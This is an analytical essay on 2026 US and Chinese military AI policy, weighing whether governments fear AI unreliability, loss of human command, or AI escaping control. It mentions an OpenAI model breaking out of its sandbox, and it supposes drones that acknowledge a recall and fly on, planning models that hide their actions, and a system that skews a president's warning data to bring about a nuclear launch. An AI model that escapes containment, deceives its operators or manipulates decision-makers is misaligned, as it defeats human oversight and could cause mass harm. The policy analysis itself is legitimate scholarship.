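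But a frightened government in a hurry would presumably still take the precautions that take little time. A power switch that software can't control costs little compared with the drones it would stop. A few dozen staff could check whether the army's models mislead their operators. The government could also propose limits that would bind both itself and its rival. Skipping even these precautions would be better evidence about a government's beliefs than its speed is.

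### The January order and the dispute with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force in a memo he signed on 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) published as its AI strategy. He ordered the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. One of the seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to such models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

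Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he gave the Barrier Removal Board authority to waive requirements that don't come from a statute. This is close to the opposite of what the escape reading predicts, and it doesn't fit the reliability reading very well either. Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, so the board might be able to waive some of its testing rules, but the directive has its own waiver procedure, and it is unclear how that procedure relates to the board's authority.

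A defender of the memo could reply that users find faults that no laboratory would. Hegseth wanted "continuous field experimentation", with feedback within days and constant updates. That is a sensible way to improve a program that summarizes reports, but a worse way to improve one that picks targets, because a fault may be discovered when a strike hits the wrong people.

The memo also states, in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", that the department must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment". An official who feared that AI could escape control and had decided to race anyway might write that. But the published text orders none of the easy precautions that such an official would want. There is also a classified annex, which might order them.

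Hegseth also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Suppliers could no longer forbid military uses that the law allows. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so using a weapon could violate the directive and still be lawful. Without the suppliers' limits, the most detailed restrictions on autonomous weapons would be ones that the department can rewrite by itself.

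Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a contract that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of people in the United States. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials answered that they wanted neither use, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces conduct lawful operations. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's measures in February and March unprecedented for a prominent American technology firm.

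Amodei's argument about weapons was thus about reliability, and the Pentagon's was about who is in command. Neither argument depended on AI escaping control. The department could have answered Amodei by showing that its tests would catch an unreliable weapon, but the dispute was mainly about authority. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz divide the dispute into two questions: who controls a system once it is in use, and what it may lawfully do. Both are former officials, Nguyen of the National Security Agency and Horowitz of the Pentagon office that deals with autonomous weapons policy.

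### The presidential memorandum of 5 June

On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum under which no supplier may be able to disable or materially modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

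A government that feared escape would have reasons both for and against this rule. In OpenAI's second breakout, the company's monitoring system raised the alarm and its staff ended the run. If the same thing happened to a model in military use, the supplier's engineers might be the first to understand it, but under the memorandum they would need approval before switching it off. But if the supplier had a switch, an enemy who broke into the supplier could use it to interfere with the model. The administration evidently worried more about the supplier and the enemy than about the model escaping.

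The memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The new version is supposed to ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum came three months after the fight with Anthropic, in which the threat to the chain of command was a company's terms of use. Out of context, the quoted phrase sounds like the command reading, or even like a worry about disobedient machines. The White House defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals*, which leaves no place in it for software. None of the three readings covers the fear that a company's terms will interfere with command, though it resembles the fear of capture in that an outsider gets a say over the weapon.

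Other parts of the memorandum fit the reliability reading better than Hegseth's January memo does. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, and the plans include a special test range. It also tells agencies to give priority to research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Some of that research would be useful against a system that resisted correction, so it is at least partly one of the easy precautions. Yet the memorandum also orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An administration that planned to contain the most capable models would not usually start by giving more people access to them sooner.

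Horowitz finds more continuity than change between the memorandum and the Biden administration memorandum it replaced. He notes that people already expected an update to the directive. He also doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out what it has written about responsibility.

### What Congress wrote

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees treat the control of AI differently in their drafts of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The House committee approved its draft on the day Trump signed the memorandum. The Senate committee finished its draft five days later and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), passed it by 18 votes to 9.

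The Senate draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, people must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its operators enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The 2023 directive already requires that operators be able to deactivate a system, but the fail-safe requirement goes further. A fail-safe that the weapon's software could not interfere with would also guard against the weapon escaping human control, but as far as the summary shows, the draft doesn't require one.

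The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It is most likely meant for ordinary faults, like the reports aviation regulators collect. But it would also give an officer somewhere to report a drone that acknowledged a recall and flew on, and an analyst who saw three such reports from different units might start asking how the drones were trained.

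Much of this came from a bill by the Democratic senators Coons and Reed, which the Republican majority accepted, and part of it from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The draft keeps the phrase from Kelly's title in a rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton added a less noticed provision, which requires the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. This provision addresses loss of command directly, because a headquarters whose staff have forgotten how to plan an operation by hand can't safely switch off its planning program, regardless of who has to approve the plans.

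The House draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to revise the directive, compared with the president's 90 days. The revision would have to include procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. This requirement is very close to the human signature that the command reading predicts.

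The House would go further than the directive by extending the rules to software that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said the department had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war in Iran. Planning a strike used to take many people with different expertise, who checked one another as they worked. A program can weigh the same considerations, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer.

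The case of the commander who approved several hundred targets, spending a few seconds on each, shows this danger. The weapon may be conventional and piloted, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover it, even though a program has already chosen the target. If the House text becomes law, it will be the clearest American rule against losing command without any malfunction.

### The missing directive and the new command

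By early December, three months after the deadline of 3 September, the department had apparently not published an updated directive. Congress did not appear to have passed a final defence act either, so there is no new official wording on control to compare with the 2023 text. The department may have finished the update without releasing it, but it published both earlier versions. An existing law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

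The delay is a problem for anyone who thinks the directive matters. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to the argument over military AI after the Pentagon used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. If the Pentagon regarded the old rules as the main protection against faulty weapons, it might have hurried to replace them. It may have let the date pass because it found the old rules tolerable or easy to waive, or it may simply be late.

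Meanwhile the department has moved quickly to get more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command to bring the military's drone programmes together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate draft had proposed something similar in June. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs a statute, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

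The one-sentence mission statement in that memo is about building cheap unmanned systems fast, adapting them, and "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive enemy weapons with inexpensive ones. It does not mention control, testing or human judgment. Mission statements are short, and the directive will bind the new command like any other part of the department. But the command will own the swarms, and its founders were free to choose what the statement included.

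### Which predictions the American record fits

The reliability reading predicts that the military will test weapons before fielding them. The written rules still follow that order, but the conduct of the department's leaders in 2026 fits the prediction poorly. The Senate draft would have the director of operational testing confirm that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds. Perhaps the armed services will do more of the testing themselves. Even so, the cut would be strange if the establishment's main fear were weapons that malfunction.

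The deadlines are also much shorter for adopting AI models than for assessing them. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. Under last year's defence act, a team of officials has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the department has until January 2028 to apply it to the major systems already in use. By then the models it assesses may be several generations old.

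The escape reading fits the evidence least well, as a definition in that same act illustrates. An AI system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this may leave out the most powerful systems, which could be open to only a few people. Somebody worried about escape would have defined "major" by what a system can do, so that a model with forty users and access to a weapons network would come first.

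Congress has also told the department to promote AI sandboxes, the same kind of isolated environment that OpenAI's model broke out of in July. But these sandboxes are meant to let staff get used to AI without disrupting operational systems by mistake, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone considered what the AI itself might do.

The department's leaders could be believers who have decided to race. Such people might support the steering committee on AGI and the research on steerability, though the committee was Congress's idea. The simpler explanation, which fits the reliability reading, is that they think of AI as equipment that sometimes fails and accept more failures than their predecessors did in exchange for speed. Legislators are more cautious, and their drafts combine the reliability reading with a good deal of the command reading.

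### What the PLA buys and what outsiders can't see

China has no comparable public record of orders, disputes with suppliers and competing bills. Its diplomats and the defence ministry's spokesman have said that people should stay in charge of weapons, but no published Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is known, and no public document specifies which tests a PLA drone must pass or who must approve its use. Outsiders can therefore see almost nothing of the testing, the first half of the reliability reading's prediction, because the PLA would publish much the same articles whether it tested for three years or not at all.

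Procurement is more visible because PLA units publish requests to suppliers. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul drew on these records in their March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article. A request is useful evidence because whoever issues it has to commit to something more definite than an opinion. They suggest that China's leaders may want AI to make up for weak commanders. This is a problem for the command reading, because the army may be seeking AI out of doubt about its commanders' judgement, even though PLA Daily insists that no machine can replace it.

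The contradiction is only partial. Software that advises a weak commander still leaves him to approve the plan, so the PLA could buy it and still follow all its rules about human decisions. But a weak commander is also the least able to recognize bad advice, or the least willing to overrule it while a superior is watching. He would lose most of his authority over the plan even though he still formally approved it.

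Procurement requests show what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it received and how its staff use it. The PLA also presumably doesn't advertise its most sensitive purchases. Demand for AI is compatible with all three readings, so the specifications would be more informative than the number of requests. If a unit asked for a cut-off that the software can't interfere with, or for tests of whether a planning model hides its actions from operators, that would be better evidence for the escape reading than another essay like Rong and Hu's. A request for software that records which officer approved each step would support the command reading.

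In July 2026, Xi called for more unmanned and AI systems in the armed forces and told the Shanghai conference that AI should always remain under human control. He may see no tension between the two because he trusts the controls, or he may believe the warnings about AI but fear falling behind. Leaders fairly often order more of a technology they expect to cause trouble. The two statements may also have had little to do with each other, since his Shanghai speech didn't mention the military.

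Slow deployment would be just as ambiguous. Zhang Xicheng complained in PLA Daily in November that some systems never leave the laboratory, and he treats the delay as a failure. But a foreign analyst who found few AI systems in service might conclude that the PLA was holding them back out of caution.

The Chinese record fits the command reading about as well as the reliability reading, and is too thin to choose between them. Xi's treatment of his senior officers suggests that if the concern is authority over decisions, it is mainly the Party's authority and his own. Nothing in either country's conduct known so far supports the escape reading, since neither is known to have adopted special containment or limits on the most capable systems. That absence is some evidence against the escape reading in the American case, because so much of the record is public, but much weaker evidence in the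 Chinese case.

### The nuclear exception

Both governments make an exception for nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use them. The Senate draft would make the American commitment law by prohibiting AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports this ban and a second one, on using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The nuclear ban is stricter because it applies regardless of the level of human judgment involved.

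All three readings predict the rule, so it hardly helps to choose between them, and it does not prove that both sides fear AI escaping control. Someone who fears malfunction would support it because a single false alarm could kill millions. An official who cares about command would want the state's leader to keep the gravest decision a state can take. Someone who fears escape would not want to give a machine control of the arsenal.

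The rule also required neither leader to give up anything he wanted, since neither was likely to let a program launch missiles in his place.

Both governments have refused in advance to let software launch nuclear weapons, however good it gets. This is some evidence against the reliability reading, under which an army would field whatever passes its tests. The usual answer is that nobody can test a launch system properly, since there has never been a nuclear war to test it against, and that one failure would be too many. That answer works, but an engineer who accepts it has given up the idea of an "acceptable level" of failure, on which the rest of American policy depends, and is reasoning about nuclear launch as AI safety researchers reason about escape.

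The rule's omissions are more informative. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the Senate committee did not adopt the proposal. The agreement between Xi and Biden also does not cover the software that interprets radar and satellite data. An American president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of twelve incoming missiles. Even if a program had plotted the missiles' tracks and ranked the possible replies, this would comply with the rule because the president would still make the decision.

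That arrangement satisfies someone concerned with who gives the order. It would worry an engineer, because the tracks could be wrong. It would worry someone who feared AI escaping human control even more, because a system that controlled what the president saw could deliberately bring about a launch without the authority to order one. The rule that both governments have accepted covers only the decision itself, which is the limit the command reading would set.
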